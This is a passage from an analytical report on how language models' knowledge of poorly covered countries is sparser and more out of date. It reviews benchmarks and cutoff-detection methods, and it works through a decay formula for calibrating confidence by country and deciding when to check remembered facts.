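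Almeida and colleagues chart accuracy for every country in every year, which could reveal an early fall, but the yearly scores for the countries of most interest rest on very few questions. The United Kingdom has 4,242 English questions, or almost 400 a year. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has 144, or about 13 a year, and Papua New Guinea has 59, or about five. With 13 questions and a true accuracy of 50 per cent, chance can move a year's score by 27 points in either direction. With five questions, one answer changes the score by 20 points. Averaging over nine models barely helps, because they all answer the same few questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the rest.

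Pooling questions from several countries would make drops in accuracy easier to detect. Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo together have 562 questions, or about 50 a year, which is enough to detect a drop of about 20 points from one year to the next. If models' knowledge of all three countries dropped off a year or more before their knowledge of the United States, the pooled scores would probably show it, but they would not show a difference of a few months.

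### Which countries enter the test, and in which language

The small numbers have the same cause as the coverage gap. Wikipedia's year pages list 4,466 events for the United Kingdom and 65 for Papua New Guinea over the whole period. Almeida and colleagues found that most African countries are in the two lowest tiers of a ranking by number of listed events, and they note that some countries have too few to include. TiEBe's set of 22 countries therefore leaves out many on which a model's knowledge is likely to be worst, such as Chad.

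Among the countries included, those with few questions may have easier ones. An event has to be important to be one of 65 for a whole country over a decade, whereas a list of thousands can include by-elections and local accidents. If the questions about the United Kingdom and the United States covered events as prominent as those for Papua New Guinea, the gap would probably be wider.

Almeida and colleagues also compared models' average accuracy on each country's pre-2023 events with the country's GDP, population, years of schooling and score on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Accuracy rises with GDP. Because the comparison leaves out recent events, it measures how much models know and has little bearing on how old their knowledge is. With only 22 countries, it also cannot separate wealth from the things that go with it, such as a large press and a widely read language.

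In WorldBench, by contrast, errors have almost no correlation with GDP (−0.19) or population (−0.14), and a moderate one with output per worker (−0.40). This may be because TiEBe draws on news, which large economies generate more of, while WorldBench uses World Bank tables. The World Bank publishes the same tables for Luxembourg as for India, so size gives a country less of an advantage in WorldBench. The samples also differ, since WorldBench includes dozens of small rich states and TiEBe has none smaller than New Zealand.

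For 16 of the countries, Almeida and colleagues repeated the same questions in a local language and required the models to answer in it. Models did substantially worse in languages with little training text. Only the language changed, so this drop reflects differences between languages rather than countries. Translation errors may explain part of it, because the language model DeepSeek-V3 made the translations and is likely to make the most mistakes in those same languages. A model has learned less about Ethiopia to begin with, and it recalls less of that when the user in Addis Ababa writes in Amharic.

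### A test in which Africa comes out ahead

The one contrary result comes from *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026). Hung asked four models that anyone can download (Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3) for statistics about artificial intelligence in different countries, such as the number of research papers, patents or laws. The questions covered 18 statistics and six years between 2010 and 2023, all before the models' training data ended. Hung put each question in three wordings and collected 35,880 responses, counting an answer as right if it was within 10 per cent of the true figure.

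The models were right in 35.1 per cent of cases for Africa and 24.4 per cent for Europe. The Americas and Asia came in between, and Oceania was slightly below Europe. All four models did better on countries in the Global South than in the Global North.

Hung does not conclude that the models know Africa better, and offers two explanations. One is that the 10 per cent rule favours countries with small numbers. In Hung's example, an answer of 40 papers is right for a poor country that published 44, but an answer of 12,000 is wrong for the United States if it published 15,000. The example doesn't support the explanation, because the first answer is off by 9 per cent and the second by 20, and the second would be wrong under any rule that measures error relative to each country's total. If anything, the rule is harder to meet for small numbers, since an answer of 4 fails when the correct number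 is 5.

One of the statistics is the number of AI-related bills that each of 124 countries enacted in 2023. For most of them the answer is presumably zero, so a model can get it right for Chad, for example, without knowing anything about the country. Regulation, the group that includes this statistic, had the highest accuracy of the eight groups in the study, at 42.2 per cent.

Hung's other explanation, that the models are not asked the same questions about every country, is more convincing. Figures for the computing power used to train AI models exist almost only for a few rich countries and China, and the models answered 1.8 per cent of questions on this and a related statistic correctly. Figures for security breaches cover about 36 countries, most of them European. Europe's average therefore includes many hard questions that Africa's does not.

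Hung's statistical analysis adjusts for the eight thematic groups, and Africa still comes out ahead. But the groups are too coarse to remove the problem. In the AI adoption group, for example, one statistic covers 198 countries and another covers 34. A fair comparison would use a single statistic, such as the number of AI papers, for which Hung has data on 171 countries. WorldBench uses the same eleven questions for nearly every country, so its regional gap is better evidence than Hung's, although the models it tested are older.

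The study provides little evidence about lag. Accuracy was 30.7 per cent for 2010, 25.3 for 2016, 24.2 for 2022 and 27.6 for 2023. It did not drop sharply towards the end of the training data, but the mix of statistics changes from year to year, which makes the years hard to compare. Hung did not test whether the pattern over time differs between regions.

The labels make this harder still. Hung classes nearly every figure outside the 10 per cent range as "confident fabrication", which covers 71.8 per cent of the responses. Some of these figures are probably invented. But if a model gives a country's 2019 total of AI patents when asked about 2022, the figure is real but old, and AI patents grow so fast that it will fall outside the range. The scheme has a separate category for answers about the wrong year, but an automatic classifier is unlikely to detect the error if the model doesn't state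 the year. Stale and fabricated answers therefore end up in the same group, and if models were further behind on Africa than on Europe, this would appear as more fabrication. Checking each wrong figure against the same country's figures for earlier years would separate the two.

### How often models decline to answer

In Hung's study, the models declined to answer in fewer than one case in a thousand, although they were asked for a figure only "if the information is available to you". About 72 per cent of the responses were wrong, so the models should have declined far more often. A user would see a number in nearly every case, for Germany and Chad alike, with no sign of which to trust.

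An earlier audit found almost the opposite. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) put 1,704 questions about 213 countries to Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model. Of its responses, 44.0 per cent were statements that it lacked the data, 11.4 per cent gave a number, and most of the rest were general remarks about the country. Hung suggests that small models decline more than large ones. This may be true, but the questions also differed. The audit asked for values in 2025, and Meta released Llama-3 8B in April 2024, so the model could not have known any of the answers and declining was always the right response.

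For the same reason, the audit cannot measure what the model knew about any country. Of the 30 countries and territories for which the model declined most often, the largest group, which includes Chad, is in sub-Saharan Africa. Hung describes this as a knowledge gap, but it would be just as fair to say that the model behaved best on these countries. Hung never checked whether the numbers in the 11.4 per cent were correct, but they can only be guesses because the model had no data on that year. The rankings are also very noisy because there were only eight questions per country. Angola is among both the 30 countries with the most refusals and the 20 with the most numbers.

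How a study handles abstention can change the size of the gap it reports. Mirza and colleagues and Almeida and colleagues count abstention as an error, so more caution about African countries lowers Africa's score. Moayeri and colleagues leave out any response without a number, so the same caution has no effect on the score, or raises it if the model declines the questions it would have got wrong. None of these scores measures whether a model that knows little about a country tends to admit it.

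### What lists could add

Most of the models in these studies are now old, and newer, better ones may have smaller gaps. But they still fail to recall many facts. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as one artist's songs that were nominated for a certain award between 2010 and 2024. People wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables, with an emphasis on 2017 to 2024. The score combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that the model names. No model reached 37 per cent without extra reasoning before the answer. Scores rose steeply when the models could read the Wikipedia page, so the main difficulty was recalling the facts rather than arranging them.

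The questions cover more than 60 countries, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran publish the source page and period for each one, which would allow a comparison by country. Lists are more useful here than single facts because they help distinguish a coverage gap from a lag. For example, a model could be asked for every finance minister of Tarsene from 2015 to 2024. If it lacks coverage, names will be missing throughout the list. If its knowledge is merely old, the list will be complete up to some year and then stop, and that year is an estimate of the model's effective cutoff for Tarsene.

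## Finding the date at which a model's knowledge ends, country by country

To find a model's effective cutoff, researchers also have more general methods than lists of ministers, and the dates they get are often months or years earlier than the declared ones. But no one seems to have published separate dates for, say, African and European countries, although small changes to the existing methods could produce them.

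### The version a model predicts best

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its pages, so an examiner can find which version a model matches most closely. The test uses perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words of a text. Cheng and colleagues took monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited English pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured several models' perplexity on the opening of each version. They treat the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

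Three of the models were trained on the Pile, a text collection that includes Wikipedia as of March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on the version from that month. Another model, RedPajama, was trained on data that include Wikipedia as of March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

RedPajama's date was almost four years too early because over 80 per cent of the copies of Wikipedia articles in its training data came from versions before 2023. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to new crawls, which bring back old pages, and to the programs that remove duplicates, which miss many repeats because two copies of an article may differ in spacing or citation numbers. RefinedWeb, another corpus, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies of its articles from other sites. A model trained only on RefinedWeb matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020.

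Repetition in the training data seems to determine the date at which a model's knowledge ends. The Pile contains its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and a model trained on a version of the Pile without repeats had an earlier date. In principle, a developer could therefore make a model more current on Chad by repeating the latest versions of pages about Chad.

However, this kind of date is a poor guide to what a model knows. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to newer models and got May 2019 for Llama 3.1-8B, whose declared cutoff is December 2023. Across 13 models, the dates missed the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years. A much simpler test missed by 0.85 years. It prompts the model with "In 2021 there", repeats this with later years, and finds the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" is more likely to come next than "was" or "were".

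A third method, questioning the model about news events, gives a date of March 2023 for the chat version of the same Llama. The model has evidently learned about events nearly four years later than the version of Wikipedia it matches best. Most of a page stays the same from year to year, so a new mayor's name has little effect on the page's perplexity. The perplexity date is better evidence of the age of most of the text.

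Testing by country would not take much text. Cheng and colleagues got the same dates with 100 pages as with 5,000, but less reliable ones with 50. An examiner could compare 100 pages about Chad with 100 about the United States, on any model whose word probabilities are available to outsiders. However, both sets of pages would need to have been edited about equally often. If nobody edited an article on a Chadian ministry between 2019 and 2023, its versions from those years are identical, so perplexity cannot be used to distinguish them.

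### Where the right answers stop

Asking a model about dated events doesn't require access to its probabilities, so it works on any model. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about news from January 2021 to October 2025, about seven a week. One question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers picked the questions by hand from about 8,400 candidates, keeping those that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it agrees with the expected one. An algorithm then looks for dates at which the average score drops, without assuming how many there are.

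Many models have more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its declared cutoff, January 2025, fits the second drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that one phase of training ended in early 2023 and that later phases added less complete knowledge of later events.

The first drop may have another cause, because models from at least nine companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, share a break in February 2023. So many companies probably did not end a phase of training in the same month. They may have used the same web text, which could have become scarcer at that point, or the questions may have become harder. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores as well on questions about 2023 as on those about 2021, which is evidence that the questions did not become harder, although harder questions would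 barely lower the score of a model that gets nearly everything right.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has three different cutoff dates: July 2024 according to OpenAI, September 2023 according to the benchmark, and September 2021 according to the model's own answer. Pęzik and colleagues' current leaderboard puts the detected date at August 2023. But the model's scores decline gradually, from an average of 0.79 on events of 2022 to 0.46 on 2023, 0.24 on 2024 and 0.11 on 2025. The model seems to have a little knowledge of 2024, as OpenAI's date implies, but much less than it has of 2022.

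The leaderboard also lists Claude Opus 4.5, with breaks in August 2022 and January 2025 and a declared cutoff of August 2025. The earlier break is slight, since the model's average score falls only from 1.57 on questions about 2021 to 1.40 on questions about 2024. The newest models on the leaderboard date from late 2025 and the questions end in October 2025, so the benchmark cannot yet estimate where knowledge ends for models with declared cutoffs in 2026.

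Refusals make some of the drops look sharper than they are. GPT-4o declined 99 per cent of the questions about events after its break, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 per cent. If post-training trains a model to decline questions about events after its declared cutoff, the test may detect that training rather than where the model's knowledge ends. The training could also hide regional lag, because the model would decline questions about recent American events that it could otherwise answer.

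All the questions come from eleven American and British news outlets, so the detected dates apply to events that those outlets cover. They may cover an Ethiopian election but probably not the appointment of a new Ethiopian minister of agriculture. Pęzik and colleagues plan country-specific versions based on regional news, beginning with Poland, but the leaderboard does not show a Polish version yet. A Polish version would be a useful trial of the method, but text about Poland is plentiful, so a short lag there would be weak evidence about Chad. If the questions were in Polish, the comparison would vary the language as well as the country.

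### Different dates for different subjects

A model's effective cutoff can vary by subject within one country. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated American facts, such as monthly inflation, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. Llama-3.3-70B has a declared cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on these facts falls to chance after mid-2021. On LLMLagBench's news questions, the same model has breaks in February and September 2023. Its knowledge of American finance therefore seems to end at least a year and a half before its knowledge of the news, even though the United States is probably the country with the most text. Comparing a model's knowledge of American elections with its knowledge of Chadian inflation could therefore show a long lag that was due to the subjects rather than the countries.

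Google is unusual in declaring such a difference. Google DeepMind's model cards for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) both give March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff, but add that in some domains the model's knowledge may be "limited to January 2025". Neither card names the domains. January 2025 is the cutoff for the Gemini 3 family as a whole, so Google presumably trained an older model further on newer text about certain subjects.

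The difference is fourteen months. If the newer text was about programming, it may not make the models more current on some countries than on others. If it was news from a few large countries, the models could be more than a year further behind on every other country. Users cannot tell from the cards which is the case. Other developers publish less. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, notes that DeepSeek's technical reports give no official cutoff.

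### Asking who holds office now

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) is the benchmark closest to a test by country. It asks models for the heads of state and government of 47 countries, the teams of 28 athletes and the heads of 23 organisations. It takes the correct answers from Wikidata at the time of testing, so the answer key does not go out of date. Wikidata also lists earlier holders with their dates, which makes it possible to separate outdated answers from irrelevant ones.

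On 18 December 2023, GPT-4 named the current holder of 87 per cent of the political offices, gave an outdated name for 12 per cent and gave an irrelevant answer for 1 per cent. The figures for GPT-J, from 2021, were 41, 47 and 12 per cent. GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023, and Nigeria, Thailand, Poland and Argentina all changed leaders between then and the test, so some of its outdated answers were probably right at its cutoff.

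These percentages pool all 47 countries. Mousavi and colleagues also chart the years in which the people named took office, but the chart pools countries, athletes and organisations. The year a person took office is only the earliest date at which the model's knowledge could have ended.

Even a breakdown by country would reveal little about poorly covered places. Mousavi and colleagues chose the 50 largest economies because models were likely to have seen them often in training, then dropped three because of gaps in Wikidata. Each country also has at most two posts, too few for its result to mean much alone.

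Their results show that a model's answer can depend on how a question is worded. They asked every question in three ways, and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 6 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent for the basic version of Llama 2. They count a model as up to date on a fact if any of the three answers is current, even if the other answers give an old name.

### A test for regional lag

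Changes of officeholder would suit a comparison of countries because they have exact dates and happen everywhere. *BlindToChange* (2026) already uses such changes, in posts such as prime minister of Hungary and archbishop of Denver, to test whether AI agents that search the web check who is in office now. It does not examine how old a model's own knowledge is.

To test for regional lag, an examiner would collect changes of officeholder from the two or three years before a model's declared cutoff, in a group of well-covered countries and a group of poorly covered ones. The examiner would then ask the model in English, with search off, who holds each post, and record whether it names the new holder, the old one or somebody else, or declines to answer. For each group, the examiner would plot a curve of the share of answers that name the new holder against the month of the change.

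The curve should be high and fairly level for changes well before the cutoff, then fall towards zero for the most recent ones. A coverage gap lowers the whole curve for one group of countries, while regional lag makes the curve start falling earlier.

The examiner could turn each curve into a date by adapting a rule from Qian and colleagues, who place a model's cutoff at the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between its accuracy on older facts and chance. For names of ministers, chance is close to zero, so the cutoff is roughly where the share falls to half its earlier level. A fixed threshold of 50 per cent would be misleading. If a model names the new holder only 55 per cent of the time even for old changes in poor countries, a tiny decline would push the share below the threshold, and the model's coverage gap would look like lag.

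The two groups should contain the same kinds of post, such as finance ministers or mayors. Prominence is harder to match. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, separates facts about a region that sources document worldwide from facts found mainly in local sources. The name of Chad's president is a fact of the first kind, and the name of a Chadian provincial governor is one of the second.

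To measure the lag that users face, the examiner should compare holders of the same post in each country, without also matching their prominence. A user who asks for the finance minister of Chad gets whatever the model has learned about that minister, however little has been written. If the examiner also picks ministers with equal numbers of news articles, most of the effect of scarce text disappears, and any remaining lag would have some other cause, such as late crawling.

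The examiner should date each change of leader from the day the successor became publicly known. An American president takes office about eleven weeks after the election, so using the date of taking office would make the model's knowledge of American presidents appear over two months more current than it is. A British prime minister often takes office the day after the election, and after a coup the new leader may be in power before anyone has reported the name.

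The examiner should also ask each question a second time with a date in it, such as "as of December 2025". Hossain and colleagues found that some models give the newer name only when the question includes a date. For those models, the outdated answer to the undated question would make the lag look longer than it is.

### What a hundred changes can show

The test needs enough changes in each group to rule out chance. Suppose an examiner tests two models, each with a declared cutoff of January 2026, on 100 older and 100 recent changes from each group of countries. The table gives invented results, as the share of answers that name the new holder.

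| | Rich countries, 2023 changes | Rich countries, late 2025 changes | Poor countries, 2023 changes | Poor countries, late 2025 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 90% | 40% |

On the recent changes, both models score 20 points lower for poor countries, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. A share of 50 per cent in a sample of 100 has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and the gap is nearly three times that.

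Only Model B's knowledge is more out of date for poor countries than for rich ones. Model A names the new holder two thirds as often for recent changes as for older ones in both groups, so its gap is entirely a coverage gap. For Model B, the ratio is two thirds for rich countries and less than half for poor ones, a difference of 22 percentage points with a standard error of about 8. This comparison is slightly less certain than the raw gap because the 2023 scores also have random errors.

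The difference can also be expressed in months. If Model B's score falls by 5 points for each month nearer the cutoff, a gap of 20 points corresponds to a lag of four months. Gaps below about 14 points (twice the standard error) could easily be chance, so a test of this size would detect a lag of three months or more but not one of a few weeks.

Groups of countries should have enough changes of minister to estimate the date at which a model's knowledge of them ends. Forty governments with 25 ministers each, who serve three years on average, would have about 330 changes a year, or about 80 a quarter. One such country would have about eight a year, far too few to estimate a separate date for it.

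Cabinet reshuffles reduce the effective sample size. If ten governments each replace ten ministers in a single day, the same few articles report all ten names for a given government, and a model may well learn all of them or none. In the worst case, the 100 changes provide only as much information as ten independent ones, and the standard error of each share rises from 5 points to 16. Taking one post from each reshuffle would be safer, but would require pooling more countries or longer periods.

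### When the answer key is late

The list of officeholders may be out of date too, probably more often for the countries of most interest. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, as they do Wikipedia, where pages about people can trail the news by more than a year. If Wikidata still lists Dubo as prime minister of Tarsene after Senna has taken office, a benchmark that uses it as the answer key will mark "Dubo" as current and "Senna" as wrong. The model may even make the same error as the answer key, because both depend on the same neglected pages.

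Using Wikidata to find the changes creates a different problem, because a change that nobody has entered never becomes a question. The sample would contain mostly changes that reached the internet's reference works quickly, which are also the ones a model is most likely to have learned. Both errors make the model look more up to date on poor countries than it is, so a study that relied on Wikidata could miss a real lag, and any lag it found would probably be shorter than the true one.

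Leaving out countries with poor records, as Mousavi and colleagues did with three large economies, would remove the places where the lag is probably longest. A better source is the original announcement, in a decree, an official gazette or the local press. Qian and colleagues similarly score answers about economic statistics against the figure first published, because agencies often revise it later.

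Original announcements take time to collect, and some governments do not put theirs online. The examiner could at least measure how often the answer key is out of date by asking local journalists to check 50 random entries from each group of countries. If 2 of the 50 were out of date for rich countries and 10 for poor ones, the examiner would know the direction and rough size of the bias in the result.

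## How sure a model should be that a remembered fact still holds

A model whose knowledge of Tarsene is two years old can still name the capital reliably, but it should doubt the petrol price it remembers. A short formula gives how confident it should be in each fact, based on the age of its knowledge and how often the fact changes.

### A formula from web crawling

The formula comes from work on search engines, which keep copies of web pages and need to know how many are out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, assumed that each page changes at random times but at a fixed average rate (a Poisson process). The same assumption works for ministers. If a Belmoran minister lasts four years on average, the change rate λ is 0.25 a year, and the chance of a change on any given day is 0.25/365, or 1 in 1,460. The minister is still in office after half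 a year only if 183 days pass without a change, which has a probability of (1 − 1/1,460)^183, or 0.88.

In general, the chance that a fact has not changed after Δ years is exp(−λΔ), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λΔ. Here Δ is the time since the model's effective cutoff for the country. The remembered answer may also have been wrong to begin with, so the formula needs one more term, r, the chance that it was right at the effective cutoff. The confidence p that a model ought to have is then

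p = r × exp(−λΔ)

Each term stands for a different reason a model may do worse on Tarsene. A coverage gap lowers r, regional lag lengthens Δ, and faster turnover of ministers raises λ.

To test the assumption, Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the intervals between changes followed the predicted curve closely. But four months was too short to test pages that rarely change, so the experiment only weakly supports applying the formula to ministers.

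### Two countries with different confidence

Suppose a newer model could name every minister correctly as of its effective cutoff for each country, so that r = 1. Its knowledge of Belmora is six months old, and ministers there last four years on average. Its knowledge of Tarsene is two years old, and ministers there last two years on average, so λ is 0.5. The chance that a remembered name is still correct is 0.88 for Belmora and exp(−1), or 0.37, for Tarsene.

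Lag contributes more to this difference than turnover does. The chance for Tarsene would be 0.61 if its ministers lasted as long as Belmora's, and 0.78 if the model were as up to date on Tarsene as on Belmora. A model with a declared cutoff of six months ago that used that date for every country would also estimate 0.78 for Tarsene, more than twice the true chance.

A single rate of decay for all facts doesn't work either. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that, by default, halves its confidence in each stored fact every 30 days. Its confidence in the names of Belmora's ministers would fall from 1 to about 0.015 after six months, when 88 per cent of the names were still correct. The right half-life would be 2.8 years for Belmora's ministers and 1.4 years for Tarsene's.

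### Calibrated on average, wrong in both countries

Now suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.625 for every minister, and users ask about the two countries equally often. It is right 62.5 per cent of the time, so it is calibrated on average. But its confidence is about 0.26 too low for Belmora and 0.26 too high for Tarsene. Regional calibration would require it to say 0.88 for one and 0.37 for the other. (Real models probably start from a worse position. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, which would add to the error on Tarsene.)

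Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a general version of this requirement called multicalibration. They were concerned with predictions about people, such as a bank's estimate of whether someone will repay a mortgage. If the bank gives everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying, its estimates are calibrated for that community but unfair to the members who would certainly repay. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within some tolerance, on each group. The groups may overlap, so "Tarsene", "ministers" and "ministers of Tarsene" can all be in the collection.

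Calibrating a model by country alone would leave errors that cancel out within a country. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found similar errors in a program that estimates how likely a model's answers are to be right, even after they had calibrated it by topic. Among answers on computer security that the program rated at 70 to 80 per cent, its average estimate was 76 per cent and the model was right 75 per cent of the time. But the model was right only 50 per cent of the time when its written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 91 per cent otherwise. In the same way, a model calibrated on Tarsene as a whole could be far too sure of the petrol price and not nearly sure enough of the capital.

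A developer can correct such errors without retraining the model. Fedorova and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error, replaces that confidence with the share of those answers that were right, and repeats this until every group is within the tolerance. In the example, it would need two steps, one for each country.

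However, a model can meet the definition that Fedorova and colleagues use despite large errors about small countries. The definition allows each group an average squared error of up to α/μ, where α sets the overall tolerance and μ is the group's share of all questions. If α is 0.001 and 1 per cent of questions are about Tarsene, the limit for Tarsene is 0.1. The model's squared error there is 0.26², or about 0.07, so it passes. To prevent this, an examiner would have to ask the same number of questions about each country or apply the same limit to every country.

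### Measuring calibration by country

Two common scores for confidence behave very differently here. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both scores.

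| | Belmora | Tarsene | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers still right | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| ECE if the model always says 0.625 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Brier score if it always says 0.625 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Brier score if it says 0.88 and 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The overall ECE is zero, so it does not reveal the problem. The overall Brier score improves from 0.23 to 0.17 when the model states the right confidence for each country, but nobody could tell from 0.23 alone that anything was wrong.

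Brier scores for different countries are not directly comparable, because it is harder to predict whether a minister is still in office when the chance is 37 per cent, as in Tarsene, than when it is 88 per cent, as in Belmora. Even with ideal confidence, the model would score 0.23 on Tarsene, which is worse than the 0.17 it gets on Belmora with the wrong confidence. A fairer measure is the difference between the model's score for a country and the best score possible with a single confidence for that country. That difference is about 0.07 for both countries.

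ECE has a different weakness in that small samples inflate it. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 25 questions about a country, each with a confidence of 0.5, would have an ECE of about 0.08 on average by chance alone.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives the example of a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and gives 30 per cent confidence for every answer. Its calibration error is almost zero, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to trust. A model that gives 0.37 confidence for every minister of Tarsene has the same problem.

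Grimbly measured how much poor ranking of answers by confidence limits what models can answer in 16 African languages. The models withheld their least confident answers until their error rate was no higher than in English. On one set of exam questions, they could then answer only 7.6 per cent, and recalibrating their confidence did not raise that share. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covers more than 100 languages, also reports systematic differences in calibration between English and the other languages. Both studies compare languages, so neither shows whether confidence is less reliable for some countries or for older knowledge.

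### When an answer is worth checking

An assistant should check a remembered answer when the expected cost of being wrong exceeds the cost of checking:

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose a search takes ten seconds and correcting a wrong name takes the user a minute. Without a search, the expected loss is 0.12 × 60, or about 7 seconds, for Belmora and 0.63 × 60, or about 38 seconds, for Tarsene. The assistant should therefore answer from memory about Belmora and search for Tarsene. If its confidence were 0.625 for both names, it would estimate a loss of 22.5 seconds for each and search for both.

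Checking an answer about Belmora's ministers is worthwhile if a wrong answer would be more than 8.5 times as bad as having to check. For Tarsene's ministers, the threshold is 1.6. With a confidence of 0.625, the assistant uses a threshold of 2.7 for both countries, so it fails to check Tarsene's ministers when the ratio is between 1.6 and 2.7, and checks Belmora's needlessly when it is between 2.7 and 8.5. Outside these ranges, its poor calibration doesn't affect the decision. If an outdated visa rule could make a traveller miss a flight, and that would be 500 times as bad as having to search, the assistant should check even when it is 99 per cent sure of its answer.

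The rule also determines how long a model can rely on a remembered fact without checking it. For r = 1, checking becomes worthwhile once Δ exceeds −ln(1 − c)/λ, where c is the loss from checking divided by the loss from a wrong answer. If checking takes ten seconds and a wrong answer wastes a minute, the model can rely on the names of Belmora's ministers for about nine months and those of Tarsene's for a little over four.

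These figures assume that a search always finds the current answer. If it did so only half the time for Tarsene, a wrong answer would have to be 3.2 times as bad as the burden of searching, instead of 1.6 times, to justify the search. A staleness warning takes the user only a moment to read, so it is worth giving even when the model is too confident to justify a search, but it leaves the user to check the answer.

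Looking up every fact would be wasteful. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53 per cent of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that have not changed. If an assistant looked up Belmora's ministers every time, 88 per cent of its lookups would return the name it already had.

An assistant should give priority to searching for the facts that change fastest, because it searches when the user asks and the answer only has to be right then. A web crawler needs a different strategy because it stores its copies for later. Cho and Garcia-Molina considered five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and a crawler that can make five visits a day in all. To keep as many copies as possible up to date, the crawler should visit the slowest page 1.15 times a day and the fastest page never, because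 a copy of the fastest page goes out of date almost at once. The same reasoning applies to a developer who is deciding which facts to refresh by further training.

### Elections and coups

The formula assumes that a fact is equally likely to change on any day, but elections make change more likely on known dates. Web pages can also change on a regular schedule. Grimes and O'Brien (2008), in *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, crawled 29,000 fast-changing pages every hour and found that many changed at intervals of exactly 24 hours, more than a Poisson process predicts.

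One remedy is to let the rate vary over time, as *Managing Periodically Updated Data in Relational Databases* does for copies of databases. The rate summed over the period then replaces λΔ. For example, a president might face an election every four years, with a 50% chance of losing each one, and otherwise leave office at a rate of 0.04 a year. A model whose knowledge is six months old should be 0.98 confident that the president is still in office if there has been no election since its cutoff, and 0.49 confident if there has been one. A constant rate would give 0.92 in both cases.

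Coups have no scheduled date, so the original formula suits them better than it suits elections, provided that someone knows the rate. But coups also make the electoral calendar unreliable. Guinea-Bissau voted for a president on 23 November 2025. International IDEA's *Guinea-Bissau* (2025) records that three days later, one day before the results were due, officers seized power and installed General Horta N'Tam for a year. According to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), the junta at first refused to set a timetable, then scheduled elections for 6 December 2026. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the junta postponed them to November 2028. A model that had learned about the December vote but not the postponement would, after 6 December, become less confident that N'Tam was still in power, without good reason.

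Other events that could make a remembered fact outdated are unscheduled. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes a revolt by young soldiers that August. A model could allow for such events only by assuming a higher average rate of change.

### Change rates from patchy records

That average has to be calculated from data, and several of the obvious sources are no longer updated. *Archigos* covers national leaders from 1875 to the end of 2015. REIGN, a monthly dataset on leaders and elections published by One Earth Future, had more than 130,000 entries by April 2019. Collection ended in 2021, according to *The Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance Dataset (Regime data)*, the documentation of an archived copy. A newer source, QoG's *Number of years the leader in office continuously*, covers 176 countries up to 2023.

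Most countries, rich or poor, have enough records to estimate roughly how often their national leaders change, although a sixty-year average may be a poor guide after a recent series of coups. Rates of change are harder to estimate for ministers, fees and visa rules. Records of when these changed are probably scarcest in the countries with little training text.

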